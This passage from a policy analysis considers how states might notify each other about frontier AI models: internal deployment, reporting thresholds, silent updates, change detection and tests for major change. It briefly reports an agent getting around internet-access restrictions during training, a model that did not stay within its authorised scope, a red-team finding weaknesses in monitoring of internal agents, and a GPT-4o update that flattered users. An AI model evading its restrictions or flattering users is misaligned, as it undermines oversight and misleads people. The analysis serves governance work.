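Charnock and colleagues also pick out four items that would take developers little effort to report and would inform outsiders most: the gap between internal and public models, the safety measures, the share of training changes that experts review, and the behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond. Developers would publish a general version and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of its models changes significantly.

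Only part of this information belongs in a message to a rival state. A detailed list of monitoring systems would help a foreign intelligence service steal or sabotage the model, and the governance items would mean little to a recipient who couldn't check them. To judge whether a developer had started to automate its research, another government would need to know only the gap between the developer's internal and public models, the kinds of tasks the internal models do, and how much humans review the work.

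The standard that Delaney and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, focuses on when to report. A developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than its public ones. If so, it checks its existing safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The argument must cover whether the model, or an employee who misuses it, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If any of these has grown since the last report, the developer must send a new safety case or a partial update within 14 days. It also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

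This procedure handles gradual change better than a single trigger does. Adding one tool or rewording a model's standing instructions would not require a special report, but the effects of 50 such changes would appear in the next quarterly report. The procedure's weakness is that the developer decides whether its own argument still holds. Kwon and Casper describe a system that is retrained daily and gains new tools throughout February. By March it could be far more capable than the version assessed in January, even though the developer judged each change minor.

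An agreement between states could adopt both the 14-day deadline and the quarterly schedule. Unlike a public release or a publication of weights, internal use gives hospitals and banks nothing specific to prepare for, so notice within two weeks after it starts would be almost as useful as advance notice. The developer would also not have to predict when internal use will start, since it tends to grow gradually.

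### How large is large

Notifying other states of every internal experiment would be useless, so the trigger for notification needs some measure of scale, such as the computing power the model uses, the number of agents running or how long the model has been in use. The trigger could also depend on what the model has permission to do, or on the share of the developer's research that it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 20,000 agents on an unreleased model that uses 500 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word). Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token, so each token takes about 10^12 operations. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, together they write a million tokens a second. That comes to about 8.6 × 10^22 operations a day, or 2.6 × 10^24 in 30 days, not counting the text they read. The developer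 has used the model for 42 days, lets it change training software without anyone's approval, and credits it with leading 25 per cent of research projects.

| Measure | Invented trigger | The developer's figure | A way to avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10^24 operations in 30 days | 2.6 × 10^24 | Train a smaller model on its answers, with 150 billion active weights, which needs 7.8 × 10^23 |
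| Number of agents | 10,000 at a time | 20,000 | Run 9,900 agents at twice the speed |
| Duration | 30 days with one model | 42 days | Replace the model with a retrained version every four weeks |
| Access rights | Can change training software without prior human approval | Yes | Have an employee approve changes in batches of several hundred |
| Share of research | Leads 20 per cent of projects | 25 per cent | Count a project as human-led if an employee proposed it |

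The developer crosses every threshold in the table and could get back under each of them within weeks, but some thresholds are much easier to get under than others. Relabelling projects or approving changes in bulk takes almost no effort, while training a smaller model takes substantial work and will probably give a somewhat worse result. This supports Kwon and Casper's view that a limit on the total computing used to run a model is harder to game than a description of what the model does.

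A threshold based on computing power can also require notice of harmless work. A company might use its new model to sort billions of old customer messages and pass 10^24 operations without doing any AI research. The number of agents is even less informative, because an agent can be one slow assistant or a coordinator that directs hundreds of helpers. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 can't be compared with another company's unless both count agents in the same way. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers for the number and duration of their internal deployments, but gave both a lower priority than tasks, autonomy and monitoring.

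The share of research comes closest to what a foreign government wants to know, but it is also the easiest figure to manipulate. Delaney and colleagues list more concrete substitutes. A developer could compare its spending on running models for research with its researchers' salaries, or compare the computing used by model-designed experiments with that used by human-designed ones. An accountant could check spending more easily than a judgement about who "led" a project. But salaries differ between countries, so the same ratio of spending to salaries could describe quite different laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco.

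Access rights deserve substantial weight even though they are hard to measure precisely. A model that only proposes code can't do much by itself, while one that can start training runs could influence its successor without anyone noticing. Crossing either the computing threshold or the access threshold could therefore trigger a notice. In the example, a developer that switched to the smaller model would still owe a notice unless it also put people back in charge of changes. Some developers would have people approve changes without examining them, so a notice should also give the share of changes that an expert reviews.

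Splitting is easier to deal with here than with military exercises. The agreement could add up the computing for all versions descended from the same large training run, so that replacing the model every month would not restart the count. The total would also have to include smaller models trained on the larger one's answers, or the avoidance method in the top row of the table would still work.

Other governments could not check any of this from outside, because they can't count the agents in a data centre or read a model's permissions. Even a company's own government may depend on what the company reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written reports can embarrass them later. That view is optimistic about companies and even more optimistic about rival states, since a government that sent a false notice would be unlikely to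 publish the evidence.

Outside inspection is possible, however. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, which METR published in May 2026. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. All four companies are American and gave access voluntarily. If Chinese developers accepted a similar inspection by an institute that both governments trusted, the institute could confirm that a notice was roughly right without passing on the details.

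### Whether a notice would speed up a rival

The main reason to expect resistance to notices of internal use is that they may reveal a lead the developer had hoped to keep secret for months, whereas a notice of a public launch reveals a date that everyone will soon know. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had begun to lead a quarter of its developer's research, Chinese officials might give their own laboratories more chips and less supervision. American officials would be tempted to do the same if Beijing sent such a notice. Charnock and colleagues warn of this danger even among companies, where news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own.

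A notice could also help thieves by telling them which company has something worth stealing. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier to steal than one sold to the public, and it may be harder. But a spy agency has limited staff, so it would benefit from knowing which company to target.

Governments could reveal less to rivals by reporting ranges instead of exact figures, for example that models lead less than 10 per cent of a developer's research, between 10 and 50 per cent, or more than half. Anthropic would have moved from the lowest range to the middle one between February and August 2026, and a rival would not have learned whether the figure was 11 or 49 per cent. Ranges would hide the size of a lead better than its existence, because the rival would still have learned of the move, which was probably the most important information.

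Delay can also make it less risky to disclose that a model exists. If each government sent its figures three months late, a rival would have little chance to react while the lead was fresh. But the same delay would make the notice nearly useless as a warning of a sudden jump in capabilities. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, so a notice with a three-month delay would have reached Beijing in late May, after newspapers had been writing about the model for weeks. If a model never leaves the developer, a notice three months late could still be the only information other governments receive about it.

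Periodic summaries also hide the timing, because every government sends them every three months whether or not anything has just happened. A special notice would show that something had. If ten developers worldwide qualified, there would be 40 summaries a year, few enough for an official to read them all. If a developer started using a model just after a summary, that use could go unreported for up to three months, as it can under California's law.

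Secrecy can also encourage a race. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and the government built more missiles partly in response. A government that knows nothing about a rival's internal models may also assume the worst. A summary that placed the rival's laboratories in the lowest range might calm it, if it believed the summary, but one that placed them in the highest range would alarm it. Notices of internal use would therefore reduce mistrust most when neither side was far ahead, and they would be hardest to send when one side was.

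Companies have weakened the objection by publishing so much themselves. Readers in Beijing could see Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent in September. For developers that open, a summary in ranges would reveal less than their own websites do. It would reveal most about developers that publish nothing, whose governments have the strongest reasons to object. The objection is therefore strong against immediate, exact notices but weak against a late summary in ranges. States might well agree to such a modest measure before they agreed to anything stricter.

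### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. If states had to notify each other of public releases two or three days in advance, the American government would not have had to send a notice about the model, because OpenAI shelved the release before one was due.

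If OpenAI's researchers had already relied on the model for their own work, a duty to notify internal deployment would have started then, regardless of the decision to shelve the release. If they had only tested it, the definition would not have covered it, and foreign governments would have received no notice of a model that its own developer considered too unreliable to sell, even though they would probably want to know about it.

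Widening the definition to include tests would be a mistake, because it would then cover every model that fails in the laboratory and goes no further. It would be better for the quarterly summary to name any model above the threshold that a developer had finished training and then withheld for safety reasons, whether or not anybody had used it. The government sending the summary might object that this advertises a national champion's failure, but newspapers reported OpenAI's difficulties within days, and a company that holds back a dangerous model gives other governments some reason for confidence.

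The case also shows that internal use can stop and start again. By 25 September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI had said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. If the pause ended any internal deployment of GPT-6.1 Astra, a rule that counted only the first use would not require another notification when the work resumed. The agreement should therefore treat a restart after a safety pause as a new event. OpenAI may have retrained the model before the restart to stay within its limits, and the governments would then have to decide whether it was still the same model.

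## Changes to a model already in use

OpenAI could retrain GPT-6.1 Astra during its pause and keep the name. Developers often change a model after release without renaming it, and they can change more than its weights. The model name in an old notice between governments may therefore no longer refer to the same system.

### What can change under the same name

A change can affect a system's capability, its behaviour or its reach. Capability is what the system can do when somebody uses it skilfully. Behaviour is how it tends to respond to ordinary requests, such as whether it refuses, flatters the user or answers briefly. Reach is how many people can use it and how many other computer systems it can act on.

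| What changes | What it mainly alters | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further post-training | Capability and behaviour | The developer; outsiders can only infer it from the answers |
| Standing instructions | Behaviour | The developer, and users if it publishes the text |
| Tools, such as web search or running code | Capability and reach | Usually users, because the tools appear in the product |
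| Memory of earlier conversations | Behaviour, and capability on long tasks | Users see the feature, but not always what it stores |
| Thinking time per query | Capability | Users who choose the setting; otherwise the developer |
| Safeguards | Behaviour, and so which capabilities users can get at | The developer, and users whose requests it blocks |
| Routing of queries between models | Capability and behaviour, from one query to the next | Mostly the developer |
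| Who has access | Reach | Anyone who tries to sign up |

Only further post-training produces new weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year. Each involved new post-training, and ChatGPT users knew all the resulting models as GPT-4o.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, sometimes without permission. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates. A government can't give advance notice of a change that the company's own managers didn't approve.

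Routing is particularly hard to study from outside. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI moves especially sensitive conversations to models that reason at greater length, and that researchers cannot test this automatically on a large scale. Two people using the same product on the same day may therefore get answers from different models.

Loosening a safeguard lets users reach capabilities that the model already had. To a foreign cyber defence agency, that could matter as much as new training. Giving more people access to a model can matter too, even if nothing else changes. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra for a limited set of organisations, it planned to open the same model to ChatGPT subscribers within days.

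### Silent updates, faults and false impressions

A silent update is a deliberate change that a developer makes to a system in use without telling users or governments. If the developer publishes the change, usually with a new version number or date, it is an announced version. A fault is an unintended change to the system, which the developer may not notice for weeks.

Users can also believe that a model has changed when it hasn't. A model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a good answer on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday. People who come to rely on a model may give it harder work and then find it less impressive. An official who notices that a foreign model's answers seem different can't easily tell whether the model itself has changed.

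The best-known study of the problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now dated. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In one task, the models had to reason step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

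The study's own data largely support critics who said that GPT-4's apparent sharp decline in mathematics reflected altered behaviour rather than lost ability. The June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It called nearly every number composite, which was correct about half the time. Without that instruction, the two versions scored 59.6 and 51.0 per cent, a much smaller difference. A user who got the June version to write out its reasoning in some other way might have recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the study didn't test this.

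A government worried about dangerous skills would want to know what a model can do, and a lower score on one set of prompts is poor evidence that the model has lost an ability. A company whose software depended on the March answers would have had a problem whether or not the model had lost an ability. OpenAI offered both dated versions through its API at the same time, so the researchers compared two labelled versions and did not catch a silent update.

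Kirgis and colleagues came closer to detecting such a change. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudo-science, and had another model play a troubled user for 20 turns. A grading model counted good behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion. They compared their results with an earlier run of the same prompts. In mid-August 2025, the OpenAI model that programmers reached under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" behaved badly about ten times as often as it behaved well. By early October, the proportions had roughly reversed.

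GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in how the researchers ran the test is a less likely explanation. But the sample is small, and customers should expect the model behind a name ending in "latest" to change, although they can't tell from the name when or how it changed.

### An update that lasted four days

In April 2025, users of GPT-4o had three different systems under one name in less than a week. OpenAI began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's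 first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, it did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company did not actively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later called this an error.

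A duty to notify other states of important updates would not have helped. The people who knew most about this update thought it was minor, so the American government would have had nothing to send. Even if OpenAI had told officials, and they had passed the news on two or three days before the release, other governments would have read about a small improvement in the model's personality and received a correction within the week. They could learn much more from an account written afterwards, like the one OpenAI published on 2 May. The episode is also a reason for caution about any trigger that depends on how large a developer expects a change to be.

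### Faults that nobody announced

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes changes that the developer didn't know about. From 5 August 2025, some requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in a compiler (a program that prepares code to run on particular chips), sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

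Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's. A foreign agency that tested the model through Google would almost certainly have missed the misrouting.

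On 12 September the company announced in a status page post, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

These three faults made the models worse, which threatens no other country, so states could leave such cases out of an agreement. They would use the incident channel to report a fault that switched off a safeguard or opened a restricted model to the public.

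### Detecting a change from the answers

A government that suspects a silent update can compare the model's current answers with a sample stored before the suspected change. An unchanged model also varies its answers, so the tester has to show that the two sets differ by more than chance. Checking whether a provider is really running the model it advertises generally requires a trusted copy of that model.

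For the first task, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two first words are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. At the lowest setting for randomness, an unchanged model sometimes answers with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then answers with the same word every time.

One such prompt is not enough. If each word comes up half the time, three requests to an unchanged model will produce the same word all three times in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening on every one of five prompts is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. The researchers' method therefore sends five prompts three times each and measures how much the answers differ from the stored sample.

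They tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered in known ways. It rated an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hourly checks would cost about $2 a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At that cost, the next best method that uses only the answers managed 61 per cent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a test that detected a single step of further training, but that test needs the probability of each word, which only some services reveal.

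The team also watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI's public log confirmed that the company had begun to answer requests for an older Mistral model with a different model. Two other changes may have had a similar cause. This is a high rate of change, but it may not apply to frontier developers, because these were cheap services and many were run by companies that host other developers' models.

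The method's sensitivity is also its main weakness for diplomacy. A different chip or a software upgrade can change the answers even when the weights are the same. A positive result shows only that something has changed, which could be a new ability to break into power stations or a minor change in writing style.

The second task is to check that a provider runs the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted copy of that model to calculate how improbable each answer is. Honest providers choose different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less probable. The method corrects for this shift and counts the answers that are still very improbable. If there are too many, some probably came from another model.

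With 200 requests per test, the false-alarm rate on 26 honest services was never above 6.9 per cent and was usually far lower. At the highest rate, a government that tested one service every day would get about 25 false alarms a year. The table gives the chance of catching a provider that advertises Qwen3.8-27B but secretly uses another model for a tenth of its answers.

| Model used for a tenth of the answers | Short answers | Long answers |
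|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |

The results for the previous version matter most, because a silent update usually replaces a model with a similar one. With long answers from the developer's own service, the chance of detection stayed at 7 per cent even when the old version wrote a quarter of the answers and the tester sent 400 requests. A real update would normally change the model behind every answer. The researchers did not try this, so the test might do better or worse in that case. The test also reported a change in 79 per cent of short-answer tests and 99 per cent of long-answer tests of a provider that openly adds its own standing instructions (a system prompt), so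 a tester could easily mistake a new system prompt for a new model.

The method requires a trusted copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models unless the developer hands over the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also assumes access to a trusted copy. A government can use such tests to check which providers are really serving Kimi K3, whose weights it can download, but not to check GPT-6 Astra.

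Testing a model's behaviour directly avoids this problem, because the tester needs only answers from before and after the change. But the result can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan altered the models on purpose, and much larger models may respond differently. Even so, a government that tests a foreign model only at its default setting could miss a change that appears when a customer turns off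 reasoning to save money.

### Two scores for one model

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same test, ARC-AGI-3, with the same weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

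The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

| Thinking setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
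| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's harness and no thinking, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum thinking. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less than the 62.7 per cent run, at $18,817 against $26,098. Thinking time made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with OpenAI's. Remembering earlier reasoning helps a great deal because the games take many turns, so the gap might be much smaller on a test of single questions.

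Journalists soon compared the wrong figures. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. A foreign ministry could make the same mistake with two diplomatic notices and greatly overestimate a rival's progress, because part of the difference came from the software around the model.

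A developer could also release a better harness for a model already on sale. Customers could then do things with the model that they couldn't do the week before, although its weights and name were the same. A duty to notify that covered only new weights would not apply to this change.

### What a foreign government learns from a version name

A version name identifies a product that a developer has chosen to present as distinct. A government can use the name to look up the launch date and the tests published at the time. If the name includes a date, as with the March and June versions of GPT-4, the government can reasonably assume that the developer intends to keep the weights fixed, though a fault can still change the answers.

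Nobody can tell from a model's name which tools, standing instructions and safeguards the system has today, how long it thinks, or who can use it. If the name has no date, even the weights may have changed. Two names can also refer to the same model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Published weights are easier to check because anyone can compare two files, but each company that hosts them can add its own harness.

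A notice should therefore do more than name the baseline, the version against which governments will measure later changes. It could list the tools, the longest thinking time and the groups with access, and give the harness and thinking setting for any test score. Developers already have this information, and most of it is much less sensitive than the details of their safeguards. The laws give little guidance on later changes. Kwon and Casper note that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines which changes to an internal system require a new disclosure between periodic reports.

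The notice could also include a hash of the model's weights. A government that later received a different hash would know that the model had changed, provided it trusted the sender. But a trivial correction changes the hash as completely as months of training in cyberattacks would. GPT-4o's hash would have changed at least five times in about a year, and foreign officials could not have told from the hashes which updates mattered.

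## When a change counts as major

A government can use a hash to detect that a model's weights have changed, but an agreement also needs a test for which changes warrant a notice. Drafters tend to describe these changes as "major", "material" or "substantial". These words are hardest to apply to a long series of small updates, none of which looks major, that together produce what is in effect a new system.

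Suppose a rule requires notice of any gain of three points or more on a skill test, and a developer improves its model by two points every month. If the rule compares each version with the previous one, no update ever triggers a notice, even though the model improves by 24 points in a year. If the rule compares each version with the baseline, meaning the last version a government notified, the second update triggers a notice because the total gain has reached four points. That version then becomes the new baseline, so the unreported gain stays below three points however small the updates are.

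A cumulative baseline of this kind addresses the suspicion behind the Zapad dispute, that somebody has split one large event into small ones. It works only if the parties also agree on what to measure. A good measure would miss few important changes, raise few false alarms and be hard to avoid. California's SB 53 suggests some practical tests too. The text archived by AGORA requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the definition covers them, how complex that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

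### The developer's version name

The simplest rule would require a notice whenever a developer gives a model a new name or version number. This rule is easy to apply, and foreign officials can check it online.

A duty triggered by new names would also have missed OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o, and it would have wrongly flagged Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two names for one model. Companies could easily avoid the duty by keeping an old name, and it would give them a reason to do so. Names are useful for identifying the baseline, but they shouldn't decide whether a notice is due.

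### Added training compute

The best-known rule that judges a change by training compute comes from the European Commission's guidelines. Under this rule, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The criterion applies only when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large first training run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after launch, counts as work on the same model. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines the same way in *EU Commission* (2025), noting that a developer's own later training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. OpenAI could therefore double the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra without creating a new model under these guidelines.

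The division suits the European Commission's purpose, which was to decide who is responsible for a model. The original developer already has duties that last for the model's whole life, so the law can hold it responsible without treating a changed model as new. An outsider has no such duties until its changes meet the criterion. A notification agreement has a different purpose, because other governments want to know when the system has changed, whoever changed it. Such an agreement would have to keep the one-third threshold but apply it to the original developer as well as outsiders.

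The reasoning behind the fraction is fairly rough. The guidelines expect a modification of this size to noticeably change a model's abilities or risks. They use a share rather than a fixed amount because the same additional training data requires more compute on a larger model. If an outsider doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the fraction applies to the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines say that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it is mainly forward-looking.

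The text is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which may be an error or refer to a later version. It also reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

For example, a developer might train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then make a series of updates that use 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. If states borrowed the criterion, the threshold for a major change would be one third of the original compute, or about 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP.

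| Update | Compute added since the baseline (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 × 10^25 | 8% |
| Second | 8 × 10^25 | 16% |
| Third | 1.2 × 10^26 | 24% |
| Fourth | 1.6 × 10^26 | 32% |
| Fifth | 2.0 × 10^26 | 40% |

Each update is 8 per cent of the original, so none would require a notice if counted alone. Added together, they pass one third at the fifth update. The baseline then becomes 7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the next notice falls due after six more updates of the same size, and the one after that after another eight. Because the fraction applies to a growing total, notices become rarer as long as the updates stay the same size. A drafter who wanted notices at regular intervals would have to set the threshold as a fixed amount of compute.

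The calculation is imprecise because the guidelines allow a developer's estimate of its compute to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the figure it reports. Even if the developer in the example reported honestly, the reported total could pass one third as early as the third update or as late as the eighth. It would pass at the third if the estimate for the original run was too low and those for the updates were too high, each by the full margin, and at the eighth if the errors went the other way.

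The rules for counting compute matter as much as the margin. The guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate private training data with another model, even for data it later discards. They exclude failed experiments, safety tests and, most importantly, the training of a larger model that a smaller one learns from. A developer could therefore train a very large model in private, use a modest amount of compute to teach the large model's skills to the one it already sells, and report only that modest amount. States could close this gap by also counting the larger model's training, but then one large model could trigger notices for a dozen small models that learned very little from it.

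A test based on compute also misses changes that need little or no training, such as removing a model's refusals or adding the better harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. It can also flag minor changes, such as when a developer uses a lot of compute to teach a model to write better Norwegian.

European and Californian law already count training compute cumulatively, but for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Under SB 53, later training counts towards the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model. The European Commission likewise expects developers to keep tracking a model's total compute after the first training run and to notify the Commission if it later crosses 10^25 FLOP. Because a model crosses such a threshold only once, its developer can then continue training it for years without the total triggering anything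 more.

### A gain on a capability index

Other governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which held the record in September 2026, scored 167. An agreement could require a notice whenever a new model scores a set number of points higher than the last one notified.

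With a three-point step, such a rule could have produced at most five notices from the 17-point rise over those 13 months, because each notice requires a rise of at least three points. With a one-point step, the maximum is 17. The real number is lower because models overshoot the step, and it depends on the scores between the first and last models. To show how the count works, the table gives Epoch's scores for those two models and invented scores for nine others.

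| Record-holder | Score | Gain on the previous record | Notice with a one-point step | Notice with a three-point step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | Baseline | Baseline |
| A | 150.6 | 0.6 | No | No |
| B | 151.9 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| C | 153.4 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 154.5 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| E | 155.2 | 0.7 | No | No |
| F | 157.0 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| G | 158.6 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
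| H | 161.2 | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| I | 163.0 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167.0 | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |

The one-point step produces eight notices, and the three-point step produces four. Model C is only 1.5 points better than B, but it triggers a notice under the three-point step because it is 3.4 points better than GPT-5, which is still the baseline. If the three-point step had compared each model with the previous record instead, only GPT-6 Astra would have triggered a notice, and nobody would have had to report the 13 points of progress before it.

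A one-point step is too small for the precision of the index. Epoch AI's tables give OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, although the model had not changed. If two models' scores can each move by 0.4, the difference between them can move by 0.8. Model D's lead of 1.1 points over the baseline might then be anything from 0.3 to 1.9, and whether it needed a notice would depend on which edition an official used. The same error matters less with a three-point step, because although Model C might fall just below the threshold, D would then cross it. The true uncertainty is probably larger than 0.4, which is the size of a single revision, particularly in the first weeks after a model's launch, when few of its test results are available.

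An outside index such as Epoch's also can't score a model until somebody tests it, so a government that wanted to give two days' notice of a launch would have to rely on the developer's own estimate. A model used only inside the company may never get an outside score.

A general index also averages over many skills, so if a retrained model became much better at breaking into computers and slightly worse at several other things, its score could barely change. States worried about cyberattacks would need a separate score for that skill. The agreement would also have to specify the test harness, or one side could report a new harness as a new model. A developer could still lower a model's score by testing carelessly, but faking a low result is harder than keeping an old name on a changed model, because outsiders can repeat the test once the model is on sale.

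Measuring gains against the world record or against each developer's own record has different diplomatic consequences. If only models that set a world record need a notice, a country whose developers stay a few months behind never has to send one, and China might be in that position for years. If each developer has its own baseline and a three-point gain triggers a notice, three developers that each gained 17 points would send up to 15 notices. That is still manageable, and separate baselines would divide the burden more fairly.

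### Whether the last safety assessment still holds

A rule can make the developer consider whether its earlier conclusions about safety are still true, instead of measuring the size of a change. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has developers of the most capable models write a report for the EU's AI Office before launch. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

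The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". This can happen, for example, when one of the listed conditions comes true or when the model changes materially through further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. Even if the model hasn't changed, the justification can be undermined by a serious incident, including one involving a similar model from another company, or by a new test method that shows the old tests were too easy.

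A developer planning a change that calls for an update must finish the update and a full new risk assessment before it releases the change. The AI Office then gets access to the new text within five business days of the developer confirming it. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends a shorter interim report at once. Every update includes a changelog with a version number and date. A foreign government would want much the same document, though the sensitive parts would be left out.

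This test catches many changes that compute and version names don't reveal, such as a better harness or a weaker safeguard. A foreign government would also easily see why such a notice matters, because it would in effect mean that the developer's earlier claims about the model's risks no longer applied. False alarms should be fairly rare, since a change such as a new writing style doesn't undermine any argument about cyberattacks.

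Its weakness is that under the Code, as Kwon and Casper point out, providers themselves determine what counts as a material change to their safety justification. A developer could also avoid the duty by writing the justification broadly. If it argues that a model is safe because its filters will stop any attack, then on paper no gain in the model's skill can undermine the argument. But if the argument is that the model can't complete a simulated attack on a hospital network, anyone can repeat the simulation to check whether that is still true. States that adopted this test should therefore ask for conditions that others can check. Even then, the test would not have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI considered minor.

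SB 53 gives developers even more discretion. In AGORA's copy of the law, developers must publish a report when they launch a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification counts as substantial. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about how they follow those frameworks. Letting each company write its own definition may be a sensible way to learn which definitions work, but two competitors could treat identical updates differently and both comply with the law.

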